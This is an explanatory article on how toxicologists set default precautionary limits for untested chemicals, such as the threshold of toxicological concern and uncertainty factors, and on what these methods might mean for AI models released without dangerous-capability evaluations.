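# Default precautionary requirements for AI systems that have not been evaluated

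## What regulators do about substances nobody has tested

A default precautionary requirement is a rule that applies to something because nobody has tested it and stops applying once somebody supplies adequate evidence. Toxicologists have relied on such rules since the 1950s because industry makes far more chemicals than laboratories have ever studied. AI now presents a similar problem. Companies release models that may be able to help a person build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and in many cases nobody outside the company knows whether anyone checked for these abilities.

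Food inspectors face the chemical version of this problem when, for example, they find that a compound from printing ink has seeped through a cardboard box into breakfast cereal. Nobody has fed the compound to animals or followed the health of the workers who handle it. A full set of animal studies would take years, and the cereal is on sale today. An inspector who leaves it on the shelf is assuming that this much of the compound does no harm, while one who removes it is assuming the opposite. Asking for more research doesn't avoid the choice, because the inspector must still decide whether the cereal stays on sale in the meantime.

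### Dose, response and the four steps

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard, which is a substance's capacity to do harm, and exposure, which is how much contact people have with it. A drum of cyanide is a serious hazard, but it poses almost no risk while it stays sealed. The dose is the amount that gets into the body, usually measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and the response is its effect on the body.

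To find out how response depends on dose, experimenters typically feed groups of rats different amounts of a substance and leave one group undosed for comparison. If the groups get 10, 50 and 250 milligrams per kilogram a day, and only the rats on 250 develop liver damage, the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, is 50, the highest dose at which the experimenters saw no harmful effect. (Older papers often use the no-observed-effect level, or NOEL, which counts any effect, harmful or not.) The dose at which damage begins could be anywhere between 50 and 250, or it could be under 50 if the damage was too rare to show up in a group of twenty rats. Because small studies are more likely to miss rare damage, they tend to produce higher NOAELs.

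By the end of the 1970s American agencies were turning studies like this into wildly different estimates of risk. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on what AI policy could learn from environmental health, the agencies in charge of food, workplaces, consumer products and the environment worked from the same data but chose different statistical methods and different defaults. Industry sued, and so did public interest groups. Congress turned to the National Academy of Sciences, whose research arm, the National Research Council, answered in 1983 with a report that people in the field still call the Red Book. In it the council divided risk assessment into four steps:

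1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause harm at all, and of what kind?
2. Dose-response assessment: how much harm does it cause at what dose?
3. Exposure assessment: who takes in how much of it, and for how long?
4. Risk characterisation: given the first three, how likely is harm among the people exposed, and how sure are the assessors?

For an untested substance, there are no data for the second step and often none for the first. Even a well-studied substance leaves gaps, because the rats got large doses and the people eating the cereal get tiny ones. Assessors have to estimate the effects of small doses from those of large ones, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether they assume a straight line down to zero or a curve with a safe threshold. The council's committee accepted that assessors must fill such gaps with explicit assumptions. It also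 wanted them to keep risk assessment (how bad, how likely) separate from risk management (what to do about it). In later reports, the council advised on when to drop a default assumption in favour of specific evidence.

That separation is hard to maintain because choosing a default is partly choosing how cautious to be. In the essay's words, "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions." Its main example is radiation, where regulators have assumed since the 1950s that any dose, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption and adopt threshold-based limits, and according to the essay, no new cancer data prompted the order.

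### How much nobody has tested

The council measured this gap a year after the Red Book, in *Toxicity Testing* (1984). One of its committees listed about 65,000 substances that people might encounter, including pesticides, drugs, food additives, cosmetics and industrial chemicals, and looked closely at a random sample of 100. Only about 10% of the pesticides had enough data for a complete assessment of health hazards, and 38% had no toxicity data at all. The data on drugs were somewhat better. The committee found no toxicity data for roughly four in five industrial chemicals, and none in the sample had enough for a complete assessment. These percentages are rough because the sample was small, but the shortage of data was clearly large.

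Information about most chemicals on the European market is still poor. In its 2019 report on the state of Europe's environment, the European Environment Agency estimated that about 100,000 chemicals were on the market. Researchers had characterised the hazards and exposures of about 500 of them well, while information on some 70,000 was poor.

### Two kinds of default

Regulators use two main kinds of default for untested substances. One is the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC), a daily exposure below which toxicologists judge an untested chemical of known structure unlikely to cause harm. If an ink compound found in cereal belongs to a structural group with a threshold of 90 micrograms a day, and people get 10 micrograms a day from the cereal, the cereal stays on sale and nobody has to test the compound.

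The other is the uncertainty factor, a number that an assessor divides a study's dose by to allow for what the study did not establish. The customary factor is 100, which allows for differences between animals and people and among people themselves. Dividing the rat NOAEL of 50 milligrams per kilogram by 100 gives 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for an adult of 70 kilograms. If the rats ate the substance for only three months instead of most of their lives, the assessor may divide the limit again, for example by 2. A TTC permits very small exposures with no testing of the substance, while an uncertainty factor requires at least one study and lowers the permitted exposure when the data are weaker.

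The European Food Safety Authority revised its instructions on such numbers in October 2026. In *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "default value" for typical figures such as the 70 kilograms above, which aren't meant to be cautious. They treat uncertainty factors separately because those tend to be cautious. Both are defaults in the broader sense of assumptions that hold until evidence replaces them. Under the guidance, good specific data are preferable to both, and assessors may depart from either if they explain why. The authority has already dropped its standard figures for how much people eat and drink because it now has better data. But Bennekou and colleagues left the factor of 100 unchanged because regulators use it worldwide, and recommended that an international expert group examine its basis.

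Regulators have another default that they rarely write down, which is to do nothing until evidence of harm appears. In practice, this treats an untested substance as harmless at any dose. Regulators treated PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in raincoats and food packaging, this way for decades. According to the same essay on AI and forever chemicals, DuPont toxicologists noticed around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. Regulators had little to base a limit on, and PFAS spread into water supplies and people's blood before public research identified the problem. Banning everything untested would also be a default, one that treats every unknown substance as dangerous at any dose. Going by the 1984 survey, it would have banned most industrial chemicals, including the harmless ones.

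### AI models with missing tests

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many kinds of work, such as translating, programming and explaining a laboratory protocol, though its developers didn't build it for any one of them. It learns these abilities from enormous amounts of data and stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers don't choose the abilities one by one, so they find out what a model can do largely by trying it.

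A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. The simplest are sets of exam questions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of the tests that AI companies report, lists four such sets on biology and chemistry for one developer. In other tests, the model gets tools and a task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with the model's help. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the evaluation organisation METR, covers policies in which developers name capabilities that would worry them, promise to test whether a model is approaching those capabilities, and commit to stronger protections if it is.

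How much such a test reveals depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, extra training or more computing time. Testers who do too little of it can miss a danger, just as a toxicologist can by using too few rats. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique from 2025, describes companies leaving out crucial tools, or running tests in which the model gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format, all problems that a real user could fix. Refusals can also mislead, since a model that declines to discuss nerve agents may still know a great deal about them. For this reason, the developers of a Swiss open model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), also test copies with the refusals removed. They give early access to outside testers too, including the Swiss government's Spiez laboratory for chemical, biological and nuclear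 risks.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers can often only put questions to a model and read its answers, without looking inside it, and that they get days rather than weeks. Two outside organisations had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Testers who see only the finished public product may be measuring its filters instead of the model underneath. More access would reduce false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous ability the model has, and Charnock and colleagues expect it to reduce false alarms as well.

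Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes containment measures, which stop thieves from copying the weights, from deployment measures, such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers. A company can also restrict who gets access. Most of these safeguards work only while the company runs the model on its own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that once a developer publishes any model's weights, users can remove safeguards more easily and nobody can recall the copies.

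### How models come out untested

A model is unevaluated for a dangerous capability if nobody has adequately tested it for that capability, even if its developer ran many other tests. This can happen because the developer skipped the subject. For instance, xAI's entry in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has no data on whether the company's models can do AI research. It can also happen because nobody thought of the danger. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve companies and found that most make almost no commitment to identify risks outside preset categories such as weapons and cyberattacks.

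Sometimes people dispute whether a test was done at all. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish a risk assessment it had committed to, on the danger of people losing control of a model. OpenAI could have done the assessment without publishing it, but that is hard to check from outside.

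A developer may also test one version and release another. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro, but published safety tests only for the first. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post that drew attention to this, now carries a correction saying that Pro is probably the same model set up to run several lines of reasoning and pick the best. For GPT-5, OpenAI had argued that results for the ordinary version were "strong proxies" for the Pro version. Toxicologists call this kind of argument read-across, which means judging an untested substance from evidence on a similar tested one. OpenAI still tested GPT-5's Pro version separately on biology, because extra computing time can raise scores and the ordinary version was already near the company's threshold for high capability. The post considers it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4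 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, partly because of OpenAI's filters, and does not rule out that the company tested it privately.

The most recent count of AI models released without published safety tests covers China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Nine models had results published by launch day, and 813 had no safety disclosure that the researchers could find. The companies may have tested in private, and the count includes years when hardly any developer anywhere published such tests, so it measures what the public can know and only loosely reflects what the companies did.

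Open-weight models from other countries have gaps too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 search of the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. The search found at least one keyword about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256 cases. A keyword doesn't show that a model was tested for these dangers, so far fewer may have been. Within the 500, the more popular models were no better documented. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) covers ten leading developers and finds that they generally don't report testing whether an outsider can strip the safeguards from an open model.

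The biggest American companies do somewhat better. In July 2026, independent experts grading nine developers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and failed Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. The graders relied mostly on public documents, so a company that tests thoroughly but discloses nothing would also fail.

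Laws in California and the European Union require some disclosure, mainly for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. They don't settle what rules should apply to a model while evidence on a particular danger is missing. A regulator could treat the model as harmless until someone shows otherwise, keep it under the strictest safeguards until tests rule the danger out, or set requirements in between and loosen them as results come in. Toxicologists have had to set such rules for thousands of substances, and to defend and revise the numbers in them. The question is how much of their work carries over to AI models, and what would replace a daily dose or a factor of 100.

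## How the threshold of toxicological concern is calculated

The threshold of toxicological concern began with a legal problem over food packaging. In 1958 Congress required the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve food additives before anyone could sell them, and defined "additive" so broadly that it covered almost anything likely to end up in food. That included packaging, because any two materials in contact diffuse into each other, if only slightly. Read strictly, the law required a petition, usually with toxicity studies, for nearly every ingredient of every jar lid and cereal box.

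For about three decades FDA staff got around this by letter. A company would report that it couldn't detect any of its compound in food, and the staff would reply that the compound needed no approval. By 1993, when FDA proposed replacing the letters with a formal rule in *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles*, chemists could detect much smaller traces, and many of the old assurances might no longer hold. A federal court had ruled in 1979, in a case about Monsanto's plastic bottles, that FDA could disregard amounts too small to affect anybody's health. The agency still needed a figure for "too small" that would work for untested compounds.

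### From known carcinogens to 1.5 micrograms a day

The toxicologist Frawley had proposed such a threshold in 1967. *The Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) concept* (Nielsen and Larsen, 2011), a history of the method for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, describes how he compiled two-year feeding studies of 220 chemicals. Once he left out pesticides and heavy metals, only one of the remaining 132 had a no-effect level below 100 milligrams per kilogram of food. To be safe, he started from 10 milligrams, divided by the customary safety factor of 100, and arrived at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of food, or 100 parts per billion.

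Frawley's figure did not account for cancer. Regulators usually assume that a chemical that damages DNA, like radiation, adds some cancer risk at any dose, so there is no harmless dose to look for. In 1986 Rulis, an FDA scientist, picked a risk small enough to ignore, one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime, and calculated the dose of each known carcinogen that would carry that risk.

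The calculation starts from the TD50, the daily dose that gives tumours to half the animals over a normal lifespan, after a correction for tumours that undosed animals get anyway. Nobody can observe a one-in-a-million effect in a few hundred rats, so Rulis drew a straight line from the TD50 down to zero risk at zero dose. On that line:

risk = 0.5 × dose ÷ TD50

The dose that carries a risk of one in a million is therefore the TD50 divided by 500,000. For a carcinogen with a TD50 of 12.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that is 0.025 micrograms per kilogram, or 1.5 micrograms a day for a person of 60 kilograms. A more potent carcinogen has a lower TD50 and reaches the same risk at a smaller dose.

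Rulis did this for 343 carcinogens, and FDA later did it for 477. FDA drew the 477 from a database of more than 3,500 long-term studies covering 975 chemicals, keeping only those that had clearly increased tumours when animals ate them. Their potencies form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

FDA's 1995 final rule, *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles*, set the Threshold of Regulation at 0.5 parts per billion of the diet. FDA assumes that a person eats and drinks 3 kilograms a day, so the limit is 1.5 micrograms a day. FDA reasoned that at this level most known carcinogens would pose less than a one-in-a-million risk, so the danger would be negligible even if an exempted compound later turned out to cause cancer.

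"Most" was on the generous side. An expert workshop in 1990 had put the share of carcinogens within the target at 63%, and both Rulis's own analysis and a later one of 709 carcinogens put it at about half. The case for 1.5 micrograms therefore needs a second assumption, which is that many untested chemicals don't cause cancer at all. Suppose that 20% of them do. If 37% of carcinogens exceed the target at 1.5 micrograms, then 0.2 × 0.37, or about 7%, of untested chemicals exceed it and the other 93% don't. The workshop worked this out for several shares, and Nielsen and Larsen reproduce the results:

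| Assumed share of untested chemicals that cause cancer | Chance of staying within the one-in-a-million target at 1.5 micrograms a day | Chance at 0.15 micrograms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 86% |
| 50% | 82% | 93% |
| 20% | 93% | 97% |
| 10% | 96% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row is right. *Origin of the TTC values for compounds that are genotoxic and/or carcinogenic* (Boobis, Brown and colleagues) reports that the workshop's participants argued about this at length without agreeing, though the choice affected the result more than any other. Rulis had used 20% and thought that cautious. The share was higher in one set of US government cancer studies, where 210 of 400 chemicals caused tumours. But the testers had chosen 181 of those 210 because they already suspected them, so the share among ordinary chemicals is probably a good deal lower. FDA's final rule gives no percentage. The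 agency assumed instead that its 477 carcinogens were typical of all carcinogens, and that an untested compound was very unlikely to be both a carcinogen and far more potent than most.

The workshop calculated that even if this guess were wrong and every untested chemical caused cancer, 86% of them would pose a risk below one in 100,000 at an intake of 1.5 micrograms a day.

The limits of laboratory equipment also influenced the threshold. Rulis first used 0.15 micrograms as an illustration, ten times stricter than the final rule. FDA assumes that even a little-used packaging material touches 5% of what a person eats, so the final limit of 0.5 parts per billion in the whole diet means 10 parts per billion in the food that touches the package. Rulis's figure would have required chemists to detect 1 part per billion, when they could seldom measure reliably below 1 or 2 parts per billion. FDA's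 decisions would often have depended on the sensitivity of the equipment used.

Eight of the industry commenters on the proposal called the limit stricter than necessary, but none provided data to support a significantly higher one. One commenter wanted FDA to use the average TD50 of the 477 carcinogens. The agency refused because weak carcinogens have very large TD50s, which would raise the average and make the typical carcinogen look weaker than it is. Three others wanted a higher limit for compounds that don't resemble known carcinogens. FDA answered that predictions from chemical structure weren't yet reliable enough to justify this. It does, however, refuse the exemption to any compound whose structure suggests that it causes cancer. The law bars known carcinogens from use as food additives at any dose.

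To use the threshold, a company must ask FDA for an exemption. FDA does a short review and can withdraw the exemption if new evidence appears. The scheme remains in force under *Threshold of regulation for substances used in food-contact articles* (1995) in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

In 1999 Cheeseman and colleagues proposed raising the limit for companies that supplied some inexpensive evidence. The limit would be 15 micrograms a day for a chemical that had no suspicious structural features or did not cause mutations in bacteria in the Ames test. It would rise to as much as 45 micrograms if it also took a large single dose of the chemical to kill an animal. The FDA had not adopted this proposal when Nielsen and Larsen wrote in 2011.

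### Sorting chemicals by structure

Cramer, Ford and Hall (1978) drew on their experience with flavourings, pesticides and industrial chemicals to write 33 yes-or-no questions for judging chemicals. Most of the questions are about a chemical's structure, and a few are about whether it occurs naturally in food or in the body. Each answer either leads to another question or puts the chemical into one of three groups, the Cramer classes.

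For example, one question is whether the substance is a normal constituent of the body. If it is, and it isn't a hormone, it goes into Class I. Another is whether the molecule contains any of several suspect nitrogen groups, such as a cyano or N-nitroso group, which would put it in Class III. A third is whether it contains any element besides carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and sulfur in its ordinary two-bonded form. Some simple salts are exceptions, but a single chlorine atom bonded to carbon is normally enough to put a substance in Class III.

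Class I contains simple molecules that the body breaks down efficiently, such as common carbohydrates. Class III contains chemicals whose structure gives no strong reason to presume them safe, or suggests that they are toxic. Class II contains chemicals in between, including many components of ordinary food. When Cramer and his co-authors applied the questions to 81 chemicals with known toxicity, the classes overlapped, but Class I chemicals generally had the highest NOAELs and Class III the lowest.

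The classes didn't yet have doses attached. Cramer and colleagues intended people to combine a chemical's class with its intake in a "protection index", and to use the index to decide which chemicals to test first and how thoroughly.

Assessors now often use software to answer the questions. The best-known program is Toxtree, which the European Commission's research centre paid for. Toxtree's *Cramer rules with extensions* adds five questions to the original 33, because the original questions had put several fairly toxic chemicals into Class I or II.

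### The fifth percentile of 613 chemicals

Munro and colleagues supplied the doses in 1996. They collected 2,941 NOAELs for 613 organic chemicals from studies in which rodents and rabbits swallowed the substance. (They called them NOELs, but Boobis and colleagues note that most were in fact NOAELs.) The studies covered general toxicity over months or years as well as effects on fertility and on developing young. Cancer was not among the effects they counted. They then proceeded as follows:

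1. For each chemical, keep only the lowest NOAEL, whichever species, sex or type of harm it came from.
2. If that NOAEL came from a subchronic study, typically one of about three months, divide it by 3 to estimate what a lifetime study would have found.
3. Sort the chemicals into Cramer classes. This put 137 in Class I, 28 in Class II and 448 in Class III.
4. Within each class, find the fifth percentile, which is the NOAEL that 95% of the chemicals in the class exceed.
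5. Divide by the customary 100 and multiply by a body weight of 60 kilograms.

For Class III the fifth percentile was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day:

0.15 mg/kg ÷ 100 = 0.0015 mg/kg = 1.5 µg/kg

1.5 µg/kg × 60 kg = 90 µg a day

The same steps turn 3.0 milligrams per kilogram into 1,800 micrograms a day for Class I, and 0.91 into about 540 for Class II.

Because 0.15 is the 5th percentile, about 22 of the 448 chemicals in Class III had NOAELs below it. People exposed to one of these chemicals at the threshold would still have some protection, but less. For example, if the chemical's NOAEL was 0.03 milligrams per kilogram, the threshold would be 20 times lower than the NOAEL instead of 100 times lower.

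The Class II threshold has a weaker basis because the class contains only 28 chemicals. Five percent of 28 is between one and two, so the threshold depends heavily on the one or two most toxic chemicals and on the curve that Munro and colleagues fitted through the rest. For this reason, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommended in 2012 that assessors treat Class II chemicals as if they were in Class III. It resumed using Class II after a joint workshop with the World Health Organization recommended keeping the class for now.

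Class III is so large partly because the questions are cautious and partly because toxicologists tend to test chemicals that already look suspicious. This selection effect, which is also present in the cancer data, probably makes the Class III threshold somewhat stricter than one calculated from a random sample of Class III chemicals.

The Class III threshold of 90 micrograms a day is still 60 times the FDA's threshold of 1.5. Munro and colleagues could justify the difference only by restricting their thresholds to chemicals with no sign of causing cancer by damaging DNA.

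### Stricter tiers and exclusions

In 2004, Kroes and colleagues combined the cancer figures with the Cramer classes. They searched 730 carcinogens for structural alerts, features of a molecule that often go with DNA damage. For most chemicals with an alert, they set a threshold of 0.15 micrograms a day, the figure Rulis had started from. FDA's threshold of 1.5 micrograms a day has little use in this scheme, because chemicals with an alert get 0.15 and the rest go on to the higher tiers.

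Most chemicals that harm the nervous system were about as potent as Class III chemicals in general. The organophosphates, a family that includes many insecticides, were the exception, with a fifth-percentile NOAEL about ten times lower. Dividing that by 100 gave a separate threshold of 18 micrograms a day, which EFSA later extended to the carbamates.

More, Bampidis and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach*, EFSA's current instructions, keep all of these values:

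| Type of chemical | Micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day | Micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram person |
|---|---|---|
| Cramer Class I | 30 | 1,800 |
| Cramer Class II | 9 | 540 |
| Cramer Class III | 1.5 | 90 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates | 0.3 | 18 |
| Possible DNA-reactive mutagens or carcinogens | 0.0025 | 0.15 |

The highest threshold is 12,000 times the lowest, so putting a chemical in the wrong row can matter far more than any arithmetic mistake. Conversions between the two columns have to use a body weight of 60 kilograms, because Munro and colleagues did, although EFSA's usual figure for an adult is now 70.

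The lowest tier also depends on how much risk a regulator will accept. Drug regulators generally allow 1.5 micrograms a day of mutagenic impurities in medicines on the market, which is ten times the lowest tier. Boobis and colleagues explain that these regulators use the same kind of cancer data but accept a risk of one in 100,000 because patients benefit from the drug.

Kroes and colleagues found five families of chemicals that are too potent even for the 0.15 tier, because a significant fraction of their members would still exceed the one-in-a-million target at that dose: compounds resembling aflatoxin (a poison from mould), azoxy compounds, N-nitroso compounds, dioxins and steroids. They concluded that assessing such a chemical requires data on that chemical, and drug regulators accordingly set separate limits for nitrosamines, the best-known N-nitroso compounds. EFSA has since added benzidines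 to its list of exclusions. In 2019, More and colleagues removed hydrazines from the list because only 2 of the 57 in the database exceeded the target.

Dioxins also accumulate in the body. Animals and people clear them at such different rates that a factor of 100 may not cover the difference. EFSA therefore excludes any substance that could accumulate.

EFSA also excludes metals and other inorganic substances, nanomaterials, radioactive substances, proteins and silicon-based organic compounds, because the databases contain nothing like them. Munro and colleagues studied organic molecules, so their fifth percentile can't be used to estimate the toxicity of a metal or a nanomaterial. Proteins can also cause allergies, for which toxicologists have never established a no-effect level.

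### One contaminant, step by step

Suppose the breakfast cereal contains an average of 300 micrograms of the ink compound per kilogram. The molecule is a benzene ring with a chlorine atom and a short side chain.

Before using any threshold, the assessor has to check whether the method applies. A literature search turns up no adequate studies of the compound or a closely related one. No European food law requires toxicity data for the compound, and it isn't in any of the excluded groups.

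The assessor then estimates exposure, using people who eat a lot of cereal. An adult of 60 kilograms who eats 100 grams a day takes in 30 micrograms of the compound, or 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. A child of 15 kilograms who eats 60 grams takes in only 18 micrograms, but that is 1.2 per kilogram. The child's figure is the one to use, because it is the higher of the two. (For babies under 16 weeks, whose bodies clear many chemicals more slowly, More and colleagues refer assessors to separate guidance when exposure comes near a threshold.)

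The assessor next asks whether the compound could damage DNA. The evidence can include structural alerts, data on similar chemicals and any laboratory results. More and colleagues recommend using at least two independent computer models when relying on predictions. If exposure were below 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram, the assessor could skip this question, since the compound would pass either way. Exposure here is 1.2 micrograms per kilogram, so the assessor has to answer it. In this example, the models and the other evidence give no cause for concern.

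The compound isn't an organophosphate or a carbamate either, so the assessor turns to the Cramer questions. The chlorine atom puts it in Class III, where the threshold is 1.5 micrograms per kilogram. The child's exposure of 1.2 micrograms per kilogram is below that, so the assessor concludes that the probability of harm is low, even though nobody has tested the compound on animals.

The same cereal would have failed if the models had flagged the molecule for DNA damage and no other evidence had outweighed them. The threshold would then have been 0.0025, and the child's intake would have been 480 times that amount.

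The method can cover mixtures that chemists haven't fully identified, provided they know enough to rule out the excluded groups. The assessor adds up the unknown components and limits the total to 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram, as if all of it might damage DNA. If the assessor can also rule out DNA damage, organophosphates and carbamates, the Class III threshold applies to the total instead.

### Above the threshold

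At 500 micrograms per kilogram of cereal instead of 300, the child would take in 2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, which is over the Class III threshold. The assessor could then no longer reach a conclusion from structure and exposure alone and would need another kind of assessment, usually one based on data about the compound itself. Exceeding the threshold doesn't show that the compound is harmful or trigger a ban. Many Class III chemicals are harmless at much higher doses, because the threshold is based on the most toxic 5% of the class and then divided by 100.

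In the United States, a company whose packaging compound exceeds FDA's threshold can still seek approval through the ordinary petition process. Nielsen and Larsen describe how FDA expects more testing as exposure rises, and EFSA's packaging experts follow the same principle.

A low exposure also doesn't excuse a company from tests that the law requires. European law requires toxicity data for pesticides and for food and feed additives, and More and colleagues rule out using the thresholds for any of these. Hartung (2017) reports in *Thresholds of Toxicological Concern* that Munro and colleagues gave similar advice in the 1990s. The organophosphate tier is meant for cases such as an unapproved insecticide that contaminates food, and a manufacturer can't use the tier to get a new insecticide approved. FDA likewise rejected a request to extend its exemption to substances that companies add to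 food on purpose.

If adequate studies of a chemical exist, More and colleagues require assessors to use them instead of the threshold for the chemical's class, even when the studies lead to a lower limit.

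## Whether the threshold protects: tests, disputes and revisions

Toxicologists have tested the threshold of toxicological concern by repeating the calculation on other sets of chemicals and by checking whether assessors put chemicals in the right class. Nobody can count the people made ill by exposures below the threshold, because if a few micrograms a day of an untested packaging compound made somebody ill, no doctor would know to suspect it.

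The method infers the toxicity of untested chemicals from that of tested ones. It assumes that the two groups are about equally toxic and that a chemical's structure is a fair guide to its potency. One chemical in twenty is expected to be more toxic than the figure for its class, but that figure is then divided by 100, which is meant to provide enough margin for most of these.

### Repeating the calculation on other chemicals

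The tested chemicals aren't a random sample, because laboratories often chose ones they already suspected. Boobis and colleagues, who reviewed the cancer side of the method in 2017, list the representativeness of the database among the assumptions behind the lowest threshold. They point out that the range of potencies hardly changed when the database grew from 477 carcinogens to 709. They also argue that the database's age is less of a problem because companies now check new products for DNA damage early, so few carcinogens of this kind reach an application for approval. But that argument doesn't apply to impurities and breakdown products, which nobody designed or screened, and assessors often use the threshold for these.

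Boobis and colleagues proposed cleaning up the database and recalculating. Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, sponsored the work, and about 35 experts from universities, companies and regulators discussed the results online in April 2021. Escher, Felter and colleagues (2023) report in *Workshop report on the evaluation of the updated and expanded carcinogen database* that the new analyses supported the existing threshold of 0.15 micrograms a day. Participants thought that a few hundred substances could represent the known carcinogens but never all chemicals.

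Some chemicals cause cancer without damaging DNA, for example by disturbing hormones or by injuring a tissue until its cells multiply to repair it. Assessors can't reliably recognise these chemicals from their structure. Such a chemical passes the check for DNA damage and gets an ordinary Cramer threshold, which is at least 600 times higher than the one for DNA-damaging chemicals. Batke, Afrapoli and colleagues (2021), in *Threshold of Toxicological Concern*, checked whether the Cramer thresholds are low enough for these carcinogens. They gathered 525 animal studies of 137 of them and took the lowest no-effect dose for each chemical, counting every kind of harm. They divided this dose by 4 for rats or 7 for mice to get a human equivalent, then by 25 to get a threshold, which makes the total divisor for a rat study the customary 100.

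The 90 carcinogens that belonged to Class III and to no excluded group gave a threshold of 2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. Batke and colleagues put Munro's original 448 Class III chemicals through the same steps and got a threshold of 1 microgram. The official value is 1.5, so these carcinogens were about as potent as Class III chemicals in general. One reason is that tumours were the only effect at the lowest harmful dose for just 11% of the 137 chemicals, so a limit that prevents the other effects will usually prevent tumours as well.

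Batke and colleagues also tested a set of 95 agricultural chemicals, excluding any that accumulate in the body, and called the result similar. The fifth percentile was 0.016 milligrams per kilogram, about a third of the figure for the 90 carcinogens. Dividing that by 25 gives a threshold of roughly 0.6 micrograms per kilogram, less than half the official one. The low figure is not very surprising, since many of these products are designed to kill living things, and European law requires test data on pesticides anyway. But it shows how much the threshold depends on which chemicals are included.

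Evidence from medical devices suggests the opposite. Plastics and adhesives in a device can release small amounts of many compounds into a patient. Builee, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of medical device constituents*, found usable studies for 790 of more than 15,000 such compounds. For exposures longer than a year, they used 130 NOAELs to calculate a threshold of 41 micrograms per kilogram a day. That is 27 times the Class III value and also higher than the Class I value of 30.

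There are good reasons not to read this as proof that the old thresholds are far too strict. Builee and colleagues calculated one figure for all three Cramer classes, so the less toxic chemicals raise it. They left out drugs and other pharmacologically active substances, and their dataset has few of the heavily halogenated compounds in Munro's. Where no study of a compound found any harm, they used the highest dose tested. They also compare their results with Kenyon and colleagues' analysis of larger datasets that included drugs and pesticides. The fifth percentile for long studies in that analysis was about 41 times lower. Dividing it by 100 gives roughly 1 microgram per kilogram, close to the official Class III value.

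| Chemicals | Number | Threshold (micrograms per kilogram a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Munro's Class III, recalculated by Batke and colleagues | 448 | 1 |
| Class III carcinogens that don't damage DNA (Batke and colleagues) | 90 | 2 |
| Agricultural chemicals (from Batke and colleagues' percentile) | at most 95 | about 0.6 |
| Compounds from drug packaging and delivery systems, all classes (Patlewicz and colleagues, cited by Builee and colleagues) | 143 | 1.7 |
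| Medical device compounds, all classes (Builee and colleagues) | 130 | 41 |

The 1.7 figure has a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to about 17, so it is compatible with a threshold well below or well above the official one. Batke and colleagues also cite a value of 7.9 for Class III chemicals in cosmetics. Most of these recalculations match the Class III threshold or would raise it, and one would lower it.

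All of them still have the original difficulty, because they use chemicals with data. More than 13,000 of the device compounds had no toxicity information in the European registration database that Builee and colleagues searched. European law requires more studies as a company makes or imports more of a substance, so the compounds with data are probably the ones industry uses in bulk, and nobody knows whether the rest are equally mild.

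A more direct check compares the official safe doses of chemicals that regulators have assessed with the thresholds those chemicals would have been given if untested. *In Silico Prediction of Chronic Oral Reference Doses for PIANO Target Analytes* cites such a comparison by Pham and colleagues, in which the published safe doses averaged about six times the thresholds. That is reassuring, but an average doesn't show how many chemicals had a safe dose below their threshold, or how far below.

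### Chemicals the threshold would fail

Batke and colleagues got their reassuring result after removing 25 of the 137 carcinogens: 20 that build up in the human body and 5 steroids. Removing them was fair, since both groups are on the official list of exclusions, but it raised the fifth percentile from 1.9 to about 60 micrograms per kilogram, converted to a human equivalent. The lower figure is barely above the Class III threshold of 1.5, so somebody exposed at the threshold to a chemical at that percentile would have almost no safety margin. Removing similar numbers of chemicals at random had much less effect.

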